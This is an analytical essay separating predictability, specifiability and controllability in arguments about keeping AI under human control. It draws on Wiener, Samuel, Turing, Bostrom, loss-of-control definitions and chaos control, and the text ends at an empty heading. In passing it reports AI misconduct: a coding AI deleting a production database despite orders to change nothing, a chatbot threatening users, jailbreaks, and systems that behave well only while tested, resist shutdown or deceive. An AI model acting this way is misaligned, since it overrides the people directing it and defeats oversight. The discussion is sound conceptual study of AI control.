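# Predictability, specifiability and controllability: how to keep them apart in arguments about AI control

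## The three claims and how they came to be run together

Predictability, specifiability and controllability are three properties that people attribute or deny to artificial intelligence (AI) systems when they debate whether humans can keep such systems in check. A system is predictable to the extent that someone can forecast a stated feature of its behaviour before it runs. Its intended behaviour is specifiable if someone can write a description of it that settles every case correctly. The system is controllable if people can stop or correct it in time to keep its effects within acceptable limits.

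Arguments in this debate often begin with one of these properties and end with another. A pessimist may reason that nobody can predict a machine cleverer than its makers, so nobody can control it. An optimist may reason that engineers wrote the program and can rewrite it, so the machine must stay under their control. Each step needs a linking premise, which people tend to leave out. In a 1960 article, the mathematician Norbert Wiener criticized one such step and took another himself.

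### The chess engine

A chess engine shows how much the three properties can differ. Its makers cannot predict its next move. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes this point about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and about AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. Their developers could predict only that each program would try to win.

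The chess engine's goal, however, can be stated briefly. The laws of chess define legal moves, checkmate and draws, and the makers need only add that a win is better than a draw and a draw is better than a loss. Anyone at the keyboard can also stop the engine mid-game by closing the program.

The engine is easy to control because it acts only on a board, a lost game does no lasting harm, and nothing in the program works against the person who closes it. So the example doesn't show that unpredictable systems are generally easy to control, but it does show that "nobody can stop it" doesn't follow from "nobody can forecast its moves" alone. Anyone who draws that inference about another system has to name what makes that system different, such as its speed or its ability to resist.

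### Formal versions

**Predictability.** Let X be a stated range of inputs, f(x) the value that some feature of the behaviour takes when the system runs on input x, and F(x) the forecast of that value before the run. The feature is predictable to within e if

error(F(x), f(x)) < e for every x in X.

If the feature is a number, the error is the difference between the forecast and the actual value. If it is a choice, such as a chess move, the forecaster can assign each option a probability, and the error is the total probability assigned to moves the engine did not play. Calling a system unpredictable tells us very little unless we also name the feature, the range and the tolerance e. Predictability also depends on who is forecasting. A second copy of a deterministic engine, on the same hardware with the same settings, will reproduce its moves exactly, but the makers will not do so using the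 source code and their own understanding of chess.

Action-level prediction means forecasting the particular steps a system will take, while outcome-level prediction means forecasting the result without knowing the steps. Under the Elo system used to rate chess players, a player rated 800 points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 0.99 points a game, where a win counts one and a draw a half. A spectator who understands none of a chess engine's moves can therefore forecast its result against a much weaker player almost perfectly. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, on the "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. Outcomes are not always predictable, though. For two equally rated engines, the same formula gives 0.5, which doesn't help pick a winner. Forecasting the outcome also requires knowing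 the system's goal, and Yampolskiy notes that in most real-world cases people may know it only in abstract terms.

**Specifiability.** Let B be the set of all the system's possible behaviours. Let J(b) be the verdict, "intended" or "unintended", that people would reach about behaviour b on reflection, and R(b) the verdict that follows from a written rule. The intended behaviour is specifiable if someone can write a rule R such that

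R(b) = J(b) for every b in B.

For the chess engine, b is a finished game and R is roughly "the engine followed the rules of chess and won". Anyone can use R to recognise a win, but R contains no information about how to reach one. Someone can therefore have a complete specification and still know nothing about the engine's next move.

A chess engine's goal is "fully written down" only if B is limited to what happens on the board. If B includes everything a program could do with a network connection, the engine might win by crashing its opponent's computer, and a rule about legal moves and checkmate would wrongly count that as intended. The words "on reflection" also assume that people would settle on one verdict. Even if R is perfect, the system might not follow it. The match between what a system aims at and what the people it serves intend or value has a separate name, alignment.

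**Controllability.** Let A be the set of acceptable states, T a time limit and d a tolerated chance of failure. People control the system if, for every state s that it can reach, they have an available intervention u such that

P(the system returns to A within time T, given s and u) ≥ 1 − d.

P stands for probability. For the engine, A might be the states in which the program makes no further moves, u is closing the window, T is a second or two, and d is the chance that the computer freezes. When a system can do lasting harm, T has to be shorter than the time it takes for the harm to become permanent. A switch counts as "available" only if people can reach it and know in time that they need to use it.

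This condition requires neither a forecast of the engine's moves nor a full account of good play. But the three properties are not wholly independent. Someone has to describe A, which takes a little specification, and someone needs grounds for thinking that the system will respond to u, which is a narrow forecast. A person who treats the three properties as one will not ask how much specification and forecasting a given system requires.

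Each of the three claims can be made as a guarantee, which holds in every case, or as a claim of high probability, which allows exceptions. The conditions for predictability and specifiability, with their "every x" and "every b", are guarantees over the stated range. The condition for controllability is a guarantee only if d is zero. The first two can also allow exceptions, for instance by requiring the error to stay below e on all but a fraction d of inputs. How much protection a small d gives depends on how often people run the risk. If d is one in a thousand, ten thousand independent uses will produce ten failures on average, and the chance of no failures is roughly 1 in 22,000. If d is one in a billion, the chance of any failure in those ten thousand uses is 1 in 100,000. Impossibility proofs typically rule out guarantees without establishing how small d can be.

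### Lovelace's orders and Turing's surprises

In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Read literally, the second statement means that the engine can carry out any procedure that people can write out. Later readers tend to add an "only", as in a section heading in The American Scholar, "Only what we know how to order it to perform". With that word added, the statement means that everything a machine does traces back to somebody's order.

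The claim that everything in a system's output came from us is about origin, but it gets mistaken for claims about predictability, specifiability and controllability. If everything in the output came from us, it seems that we must know what it will be, that it must be what we meant, and that we must be able to take it back.

Confusing the three properties would have done little harm with the Analytical Engine. Its programmer would have written out every operation, as Lovelace did in a table for computing the Bernoulli numbers. She could in principle have worked out the result by hand, and the brass gears would have moved slowly enough for her to oversee the machine as it ran. The word "order" was also unambiguous, because it meant a list of steps. An order such as "win at chess" specifies a result and leaves the steps to the machine, so the three properties no longer necessarily go together.

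Alan Turing took up the remark in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. One version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", and said this was largely because he had calculated hastily or not at all. He attributed the objection to a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians tend to make, which is to assume that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at the same moment.

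This is a claim about predictability. Turing denied that whoever gives the instructions thereby knows the output, but he did not need to deny that the output follows from the instructions. Inferring a machine's predictability from its origin in human instructions requires the assumption he exposed, which is false of anyone with limited time to calculate. Later in the paper he also noted that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, yet may still predict its behaviour to some extent.

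Turing's reply to Lovelace does not address control, since he could still have switched off a machine that surprised him. When he did discuss control, in a 1951 BBC radio talk, he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a way to keep machines subservient. He didn't base this on being able to foresee their results, though choosing the right moment would take some information.

### Wiener in 1960

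Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with a view he ascribed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He observed that people often take this to mean that a machine must remain subject to its maker, with its operation "at any time open to human interference". He had identified an unsupported step from a premise about the origin of a machine's output to a conclusion about the machine's controllability.

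He rejected the attitude entirely, and his best reason was that understanding may come too late. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But like a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid a wall, they may understand it only long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is useless.

Wiener's main example was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. A program of this type scores each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stops playing, searches the record of past games for the weighting most closely associated with winning rather than losing, and resumes with the new weights. Wiener wrote that the program was clearly better than its programmer after 10 to 20 hours. The abstract of Samuel's own paper on the program gives a figure of 8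 or 10 hours of machine time. Beating its author was a modest standard, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* adds that the program never lived up to the claims made for it. The example still served Wiener's purpose because, he wrote, the program's tactics were quite unforeseen.

From this he concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of the person who made them, and here he too moved from one claim to another. His premise, that the tactics were unforeseen, is about action-level prediction. If "completely effective control" means deciding every move, the conclusion is true, but it only repeats that Samuel could not foresee the moves. If it means being able to stop the machine, the conclusion is false, because Samuel could halt the program whenever he liked. A reader who takes the phrase in the second sense infers that the machine is uncontrollable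 from the fact that it is unpredictable, without any argument connecting the two.

The specification had not failed either. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on what it means to control machines, lists the conditions under which Wiener thought a creature could learn to outplay its creator: all legal moves are knowable, an unambiguous criterion scores them as better or worse, and the player can adjust its moves to score higher. The first two conditions amount to a complete written goal, at least for the game, but the designer can still be outplayed.

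Wiener's stronger argument about control comes later in the article and does not depend on surprise as such. He wrote that human action works by feedback. Even if we could act to change the machine's course, we may lack the information that would tell us to do so. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. In the same way, if a machine handles its data faster than we can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This is a claim about controllability that includes its linking premise. The switch works, but people lack the knowledge to use it within T. The forecast they need is a warning that arrives early enough, which is much less than a list of the machine's moves.

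Other passages are about specification. Wiener imagined a learning machine trained on war games to direct a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may secure a nominal victory on points at the cost of national survival. He already held this view in 1949, when he drafted an essay, quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, saying that machines will do what we ask of them and not what we ought to ask. This worry would remain even if we could foresee every move the machine would make. His example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity combines two problems. The owner chose a poor objective, and although he had a working switch the whole time, he learned six months too late that he should have stopped production.

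Wiener made another kind of claim when he compared machines to slaves. He wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", with clever Greek slaves and their duller Roman masters in mind. The claim is about what people now call corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept being stopped, corrected or changed without working against it. If true, it would make control harder, but the article contains little support for it beyond the analogy.

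The best-known sentence in Wiener's article connects specification to control. Wiener wrote that if we pursue our ends through a machine that we cannot effectively interrupt once it has started, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that it is over before we have the data to step in, then we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He assumed that control was missing and concluded that the specification had to be right. He did not argue here that a flawed specification or unpredictability makes a machine uncontrollable. His advice implies that people who are unsure of the purpose should not start a machine they cannot interrupt. Later writers often leave out the clause about speed and irrevocability, which makes the sentence read as though no one could interfere with intelligent machines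 at all.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, whose program had been the example, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. He held that believing otherwise means believing either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

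So the engineer who had built the machine held the same view that Wiener had attributed to the man in the street. This view has some force against talk of originality and of machines that come to dominate their masters. If a machine's program is its only source of purposes, nobody need fear that it will spontaneously develop a wish to rule. That makes the comparison with a Greek slave look weaker, because the slave brought his own wishes to the household.

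These sentences are a much weaker reply to Wiener's other claims, because of the phrase "put in". Samuel wrote in his abstract that he had given the program the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete, redundant list of factors that might matter in play. The correct sign and weight of each factor were "unknown and unspecified". The skill that beat him came from what he had put in, but he had not put in the weights and could not have predicted the program's play from his instructions. His work supports Wiener and Turing on predictability.

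Wiener and Samuel hardly disagree about specification. A machine that carries out only the intentions "specified in advance" will carry out a badly chosen one as faithfully as a good one, as happens with the wishes in Wiener's fairy tales. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" can even include steps the programmer never considered, so long as they follow from the goal. Samuel does not discuss timing in the passage. Even if a machine's purposes come from its programmer, the programmer may not notice a mistake soon enough to act, and this was the centre of Wiener's case about control. Because Samuel makes an exception for malfunctions, his claim is one of high probability rather than a guarantee.

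The press still took the refutation as reassurance about control. Freethink shows a 1960 newspaper page with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly told social scientists that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, offered a different kind of evidence. Commenting on a 1952 paper by Wiener, he judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and pointed to how much good computers had done. That record is some evidence, and stronger than the argument from origin, but it covers machines that people mostly had time to stop, while Wiener was warning about machines that they would not have time to stop.

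Writers still use these terms loosely. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* sums up Wiener's problem as "Be careful what you wish for", which is about specification and leaves out timing. The same essay describes a permanent gap between what people can "formally specify" about a program's behavior and what the program does when it runs. "Specify" there means saying beforehand how the program will behave, which is prediction.

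## How to tell which claim an argument makes

"AI cannot be controlled" and "AI will stay under control" are both too vague to assess. A reader can usually make such claims precise by asking five questions about them.

1. Which system, or class of systems, is it about?
2. Which property does it attribute or deny: predictability, specifiability, controllability, or something else, such as alignment?
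3. At what level does it apply: single actions, outcomes, or averages over many cases?
4. Is it a guarantee or a claim of high probability?
5. Who is supposed to have control, and at what moment?

The class of systems matters because a result about one class may not apply to another. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, calls a static tic-tac-toe program fully controllable, then confines his argument to what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that a solution to the hardest case would let us handle the easier ones. That is right, but even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people may still be able to control a coding assistant. Yampolskiy adds that we will eventually have to face the hardest case as AI progresses, which is a separate prediction about what people will build.

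Replacing "control" with "forecast", "write down" or "stop or correct" helps identify which property a sentence is about. If none of these fits, the sentence is probably about something else, such as alignment ("it would want what we want") or corrigibility ("it would let us switch it off").

Averages can be predictable when single cases are not. Nobody can forecast the next roll of a fair die, but the average of a thousand rolls will almost certainly lie between 3.3 and 3.7. Similarly, a person can control an outcome without controlling each step toward it. A passenger who tells a taxi driver where to go controls the destination and leaves the steering to the driver.

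Words such as "fully", "ensure" and "100%" usually mark a guarantee. "Reliably" marks a probability, though few writers say how high it has to be.

Whether an AI system is controllable depends on who is trying to control it and when. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its developer's rules) reduces the developer's control and increases the user's. People can control almost anything before they start it, but they have no control over it once it has done its last irreversible harm.

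### What people mean by "control"

The word "control" is no clearer outside AI. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that in cybersecurity "loss of control" can mean unauthorised access to personal data, while in road safety it can mean a car leaving its driver's intended path. In the nuclear sector it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

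They found similar variety in definitions written for AI. A system can meet the definition in a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal by breaking its designers' rules, by subverting shutdown, or by being unpredictable in a way that harms humanity. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues consider a coding AI that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The incident counts as loss of control under the code because nobody could reliably direct the system, but not under the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which required that there be no clear path to regaining control.

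Yampolskiy illustrates his classification of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

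These four types differ mainly in how much of the specification the passenger supplies and how much the car fills in. With explicit control, the passenger's words are the whole specification, and with delegated control the passenger supplies none of it. The types are not degrees of controllability, because the example leaves out what happens when the passenger objects. An aligned car that pulls over on hearing "No, here!" is easier to correct than an explicit one that has already stopped in fast traffic. The types also don't form a simple scale of predictability. The passenger can best predict the next action of the explicit car, but may be better able to predict a safe and comfortable outcome with the aligned one.

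In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods of control into capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which influences what it wants. The EA Forum lists the forms of capability control as boxing (confining the system), incentive methods (arranging its surroundings so that it benefits from behaving well), stunting (limiting its abilities) and tripwires (shutting it down at signs of danger). The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists the forms of motivation selection as direct specification (writing the rules or goals outright), domesticity (giving the system only modest ambitions), indirect normativity (specifying a procedure for working out the right values) and augmentation (starting from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more capable).

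Capability control is mainly about controllability, but it also depends a little on predictability and specifiability. Designers have to forecast what could get out of a box, and they have to write down which danger sign should trigger a tripwire. Motivation selection aims at alignment, and only one of its methods, direct specification, requires designers to write down the intended behaviour in full. So an argument that nobody can write down human values counts heavily against direct specification but hardly at all against boxes and tripwires. Boxes and tripwires may not help much in the long run, however, since Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains that Bostrom wanted either kind of method in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the AI could have such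 a decisive advantage that nobody could constrain it.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on loss of control seldom explain what control is first. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to reliably achieve them. On this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, however well astronomers forecast it, and the winner of a fair lottery did not control the win. Control requires the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with disturbances, which a heater too weak for a blizzard lacks. Any lower-level goals must also fit the higher-level ones.

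This definition is about what people can achieve, and an AI is only one of the things that may help or hinder them. A delivery company can control when its parcels arrive without steering its trucks. People can also lose control because an AI disrupts something they depend on, even if the AI gains no control itself. The definition includes controllability, applied to a whole situation, and some predictability of outcomes, since people who reliably achieve a goal can usually predict that they will. It doesn't require specifiability, because Chin and colleagues allow vague and even unstated goals, such as a mathematician's goal of proving some theorem without yet knowing which. The definition also requires more than the ability to stop or correct a system in time. A company that can halt its AI within a second but can't get any useful work out of it has controllability in that narrow sense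 but still lacks control as Chin and colleagues define it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This wording explicitly includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly, which Stix and colleagues had found unclear in the previous edition. The definition concerns only controllability, so a system could be wholly unpredictable without meeting it. A stolen model that obeys the thief doesn't meet it either, because the model is still under someone's control. The report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and mostly sets aside passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*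 (2026) counts both as loss of control.

The Safety Report's definition also uses the word "control" without explaining it, and Chin and colleagues object to this. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, an AI policy practitioner calls the term "poorly defined to date". The study notes that a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a loss of control event. A count of such events could therefore contain only incidents that the Safety Report would class as ordinary unreliability.

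### The eight combinations

Predictability, specifiability and controllability can each be present or absent, and all eight combinations have at least one example, provided we fix the feature, the range of behaviour and the moment. So having one of these properties doesn't guarantee having another.

| Predictable | Specifiable | Controllable | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A tic-tac-toe program. The code settles each move, the rules define a win, and anyone can close the program. |
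| Yes | Yes | No | A short row of dominoes after the first has tipped. They fall in order, as intended, before a hand can reach them. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A forum filter that hides posts containing listed words. Its makers can forecast what it hides but can't write a complete rule for "offensive". Moderators can restore posts. |
| Yes | No | No | An irrevocable trust that pays each grandchild a fixed sum at 21, meant as "a good start in life". The payments are known, no text settles what a good start is in every case, and ordinarily nobody can change the terms. |
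| No | Yes | Yes | A chess engine. Nobody can forecast its moves, but a few lines define winning and anyone can stop the game. |
| No | Yes | No | A die in the air when the player needs a six. |
| No | No | Yes | A chatbot drafting a wedding speech that the user will read before giving it. |
| No | No | No | A chatbot whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) thousands of people have downloaded, seen from its developer's side. |

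It is hard to find something that is both predictable and uncontrollable, because a forecast lets people act beforehand. Anyone who can see that the dominoes will fall can decline to tip the first one. The dominoes and the trust are examples only because we consider them after they have been set in motion. For an AI to be predictable in detail and uncontrollable from the outset, people would have to foresee it going wrong and build it anyway, perhaps because a rival was about to. That could happen, but an argument that it will happen would be about people and their incentives.

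It is also hard to show that something can't be specified. Nobody may have written a complete rule for offensive posts, but that doesn't prove nobody can. Whether a speech can be specified depends on what we require of it. A speech that is under three minutes and mentions both families is easy to specify, but a moving speech probably isn't.

The downloaded chatbot's row depends on whose control we mean, since each person who runs a copy can stop that copy.

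None of the uncontrollable cases in the table works against the people trying to stop it. The dominoes and the die are too fast to stop, the law protects the trust, and the chatbot can't be stopped because so many people have copies. A pessimist could accept the whole table and still hold that every superhuman AI belongs in a row with "No" under "Controllable", but the table shows that this entry needs its own argument. Yampolskiy's proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence, for example, would fill in only the first column, at the level of actions.

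### Two passages put to the questions

PauseAI's campaign page *AI models are unpredictable digital brains*, which has figures from early 2024, opens with a sentence that makes three complaints about large AI models: nobody understands what goes on inside them, nobody can predict what larger ones will be able to do, and "we cannot control their behaviour". The complaints are joined by "and", so read strictly the sentence contains no inference, but many readers will still take the first two as reasons for the third.

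The complaint about prediction concerns the capabilities of models larger than today's. The complaint about control seems to concern models that already exist. The evidence further down the page makes its meaning clearer: a bug that made a version of GPT-2 do the opposite of what its developers wanted, Microsoft's Copilot threatening users in February 2024, and jailbreaks of every large language model so far. In each case, a model behaved in a way its developers did not intend, but nobody tried and failed to switch it off. "Control" here means getting a model to behave as intended, which is closer to alignment than to controllability. The jailbreaks are good evidence that developers can't guarantee good behaviour for every prompt, but they don't show how often ordinary prompts lead to bad behaviour.

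The page later discusses switching AI off. It cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's observation that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and raises the question of what happens if a superintelligent system decides that it doesn't want people to turn it off. The linking premise here is that greater intelligence enables a system to resist, which has little to do with prediction. If that premise is true, the argument works even for a system whose aims we can forecast. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, has made a more careful claim, that making advanced AI "reliably do what its operators intend" is an unsolved scientific problem. He specifies the class of systems, the people and the standard, and the evidence about misbehaving chatbots is directly relevant to his claim. A case for a pause could start from there without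 claiming that nobody can stop today's models.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world's resources to do so. Their counterexample is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". They argue that a system generally has to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, and that one that takes commands too literally would fail at that stage.

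The fear is about specification, but the reply depends on prediction and control. Behaviour in low-stakes tests must be a good guide to behaviour in high-stakes use, and the owners must be able to stop the robot when it fails. Nobody has to write a complete order. The organisation deploying the system exercises this control before it grants the system more power. The argument covers only AI systems that are given important work after such tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis.

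They write that "any system" of this kind would fail, but tests can't guarantee that. A system that misreads one order in 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without an error, and it will misread about a hundred of the next million orders. A system that behaves well only while people are testing it would be even harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility and call it an engineering problem, pointing out that defenders can examine a system's internals and don't have to rely on one safeguard. That is a reasonable answer to a claim about probability, but it doesn't guarantee that every such system would fail.

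A weaker version of their claim is that organisations usually catch over-literal systems before giving them important work. Their history of self-driving cars gives this some support. Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence, and safety was a factor in the failure of Uber's self-driving unit. But failures on the road are easy to see and to trace to a company. They concede that market forces and regulators have done less in social media, where harm is much harder to attribute.

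### Signs of a shift

A change of tense often goes with a change of subject. PauseAI's one-line summary of its page moves from "nobody can predict their behavior" to "nobody will be able to control them". The first claim is about present models, and the second must be about later models or later attempts to control the present ones. Either way, the reader needs a reason to think the later case resembles the earlier one.

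People may drop a qualifier such as "fully" or "if" when they repeat a claim. In an abstract, Yampolskiy says he will present evidence that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled". The Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* cites a later paper of his for the claim that the control problem has no solution. Yampolskiy connects the two claims with the premise that partial safety is worthless where human survival is at stake, but this is hard to accept as stated. A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-billion chance both fall short of full control, but nobody would be indifferent between them. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor call the control problem "much more tractable" on the condition that AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. Quoting their conclusion without that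 condition leaves out the part that a pessimist would dispute.

"Control" may mean obedience in an argument's premise and safety in its conclusion. Yampolskiy reasons that people who keep control of an AI may give it contradictory or malevolent orders, while people who hand decisions to the AI are no longer in control, so "neither option provides control and safety". The premise about bad orders is true, and it shows that an obedient machine can be dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that people couldn't stop or correct the machine. The conclusion sounds like a result about controllability because Yampolskiy includes safety and benefit in his definition of the control problem, which is how humanity can remain "safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He drew that definition from more than thirty earlier ones, which range from keeping machines strictly under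 human control to building AIs that "will not do nasty things".

Writers may also treat the names of different properties as synonyms. The Scientific American article refers to "the control problem" or "the alignment problem" as though they were one, then bases its argument on the difficulty of making and verifying predictions about AI, so it covers three different properties within a few sentences.

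An "or" inside a definition can have the same effect. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, adopt a definition under which developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably "predict or steer" a system's behaviour. They also write that being unable to predict a system's actions leads to being unable to control them reliably. This claim is ambiguous in the same way as Wiener's "completely effective control". It is close to a tautology if control means choosing each action, but it needs a further premise if control means being able to halt the system. Soon after, they allow that sufficient safety measures might control a system with the wrong objectives, where "control" can only mean keeping the system within limits. They do separate control from alignment, noting that a model aligned with its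 developer may give its users less control by refusing their instructions.

The evidence they assess is narrower than their definition. They reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help a system resist people, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and left out systems that are merely unpredictable. Their verdict that loss of control is "weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence on models released up to mid-2025. It is not an estimate of probability or a measure of how predictable those models were.

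## How much forecasting it takes to stop or correct a system

To control a system, someone has to know roughly what an intervention will do to it. That may only take a forecast of the next minute or the next step, and people can control some systems whose longer-run behaviour nobody can forecast. The common claim that nobody can control what they cannot predict is therefore only partly right. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) calls predictability "a prerequisite for effective human control" of AI, because people who cannot foresee a malfunction may not step in soon enough.

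### Control by feedback

A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. It measures the temperature, turns the heater on if the room is too cold or off if it is warm enough, and measures again. This is feedback control, in which each correction depends on the latest measurement.

Suppose the thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The heater adds 3 degrees an hour and the room loses 1 degree an hour, so the heater runs for one hour and stays off for two. If a cold front doubles the heat loss, the heater runs for two hours and stays off for one, and the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees even though nobody forecast the front. Control fails only when the room loses more than 3 degrees an hour. A forecast would then help mainly by giving the owner time to buy a bigger heater.

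The designer did have to know that the heater warms the room, and roughly how fast. If an electrician wires the switch backwards, the device will heat a warm room and let a cold one get colder.

A room changes slowly, though, and a small error in estimating its temperature stays small. This example leaves open whether feedback works only on systems that people could have forecast anyway. Chaotic systems, where small errors grow fast, are a harder test.

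### Holding a chaotic system in place

The logistic map is a one-line rule that produces chaos:

x' = r x (1 − x)

*Visual Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Boeing, 2016) explains the logistic map as a model of population. Here x is this generation's population as a fraction of the maximum, x' is the next generation's, and r is the growth rate. At r = 3.9 the population never settles down. The rule has no randomness, so anyone who knew x exactly could in principle calculate every later value.

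In practice nobody knows x exactly. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) gives the conventional law for how an initial error E₀ grows over t steps:

E(t) = E₀ exp(λt)

At r = 3.9, λ is about 0.49, so the error grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step on average. An error of one in a million becomes as large as x itself after about ln(1,000,000)/0.49 ≈ 28 steps, after which the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 14 steps.

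A small error grows unevenly. *Bifurcations and Chaos in Simple Dynamical Systems* (2009) tabulates a run that starts from 0.95. On one step, a small error shrinks by more than half, and on the next it grows 3.6-fold. Over the first 15 steps it grows about 14,000-fold. Faster computers hardly help, because the number of digits in the exact answer roughly doubles at each step. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) quotes a finding by Saito and Ito that even the most powerful computers can generate only the first few tens of steps of the true sequence from a typical fraction.

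Yet a controller can hold this system at a chosen value. If x equals 1 − 1/r, which is about 0.744, the rule returns the same value. Without control the population won't stay there, because each step multiplies a small deviation y from 0.744 by about −1.9. A deviation of 0.001 becomes −0.0019, then 0.0036, and within about ten steps the population is fluctuating chaotically again.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to stop this growth with small, well-timed changes to something the controller can adjust, which here is r. Near 0.744, raising r by a small amount q raises the next value by about 0.19q, because x(1 − x) is about 0.19. The next deviation is therefore about

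−1.9y + 0.19q

and this is zero when q is about 10y. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) uses the same rule at r = 3.9. If the deviation is 0.001, the controller raises r to 3.91 for one step, and the next deviation is smaller than 0.00001 instead of −0.0019. Then the controller measures again.

The factor of 10 can be approximate, because by the same formula any multiple of y between about 5 and 15 makes the deviation shrink at every step. The sign must be right, because lowering r by 10y makes the deviation grow twice as fast as it would with no control.

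Control requires knowing where the system is now and roughly what a small change will do on the next step. A one-step model that holds only near the target is enough, even though nobody can forecast the uncontrolled system 30 steps ahead. Ott and colleagues don't need the system's equation, because they estimate the model's numbers from recordings of the system's past behaviour. Later that year, experimenters used the method to control a physical system without equations for it. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* describes a controller for the logistic map at r = 3.8, set to hold five different repeating patterns for 2,000 steps each while changing r by at most 0.1 percent.

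Boeing warns that even a minor intervention in a chaotic system may have unpredictable results. That is true of a single nudge with no follow-up, but with feedback, the controller can detect any error from the last nudge at the next measurement. Once the controller has stabilized the population, anyone can forecast it a thousand steps ahead, because it will still be near 0.744. In this case control makes the system predictable, contrary to what the common statement suggests.

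The method can leave a system uncontrolled for a few hundred steps, so it is no use to someone who cannot tolerate that. A controller that can change r by at most 0.01 can act only when x comes within about 0.001 of the target. If the values of x were spread evenly over their range, that would take about 440 steps on average. Ott and colleagues found that the average wait gets longer as the permitted changes get smaller, and that strong noise occasionally knocks the system away from the target, which restarts the wait.

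An eclipse, like the sunrise, is the reverse case because people can predict it but can't control it. Astronomers have known for decades that the Moon will cover the Sun over southern Egypt on 2 August 2027. People can use the forecast to choose where to stand, but that only lets them control whether they see the eclipse.

### When feedback is too late

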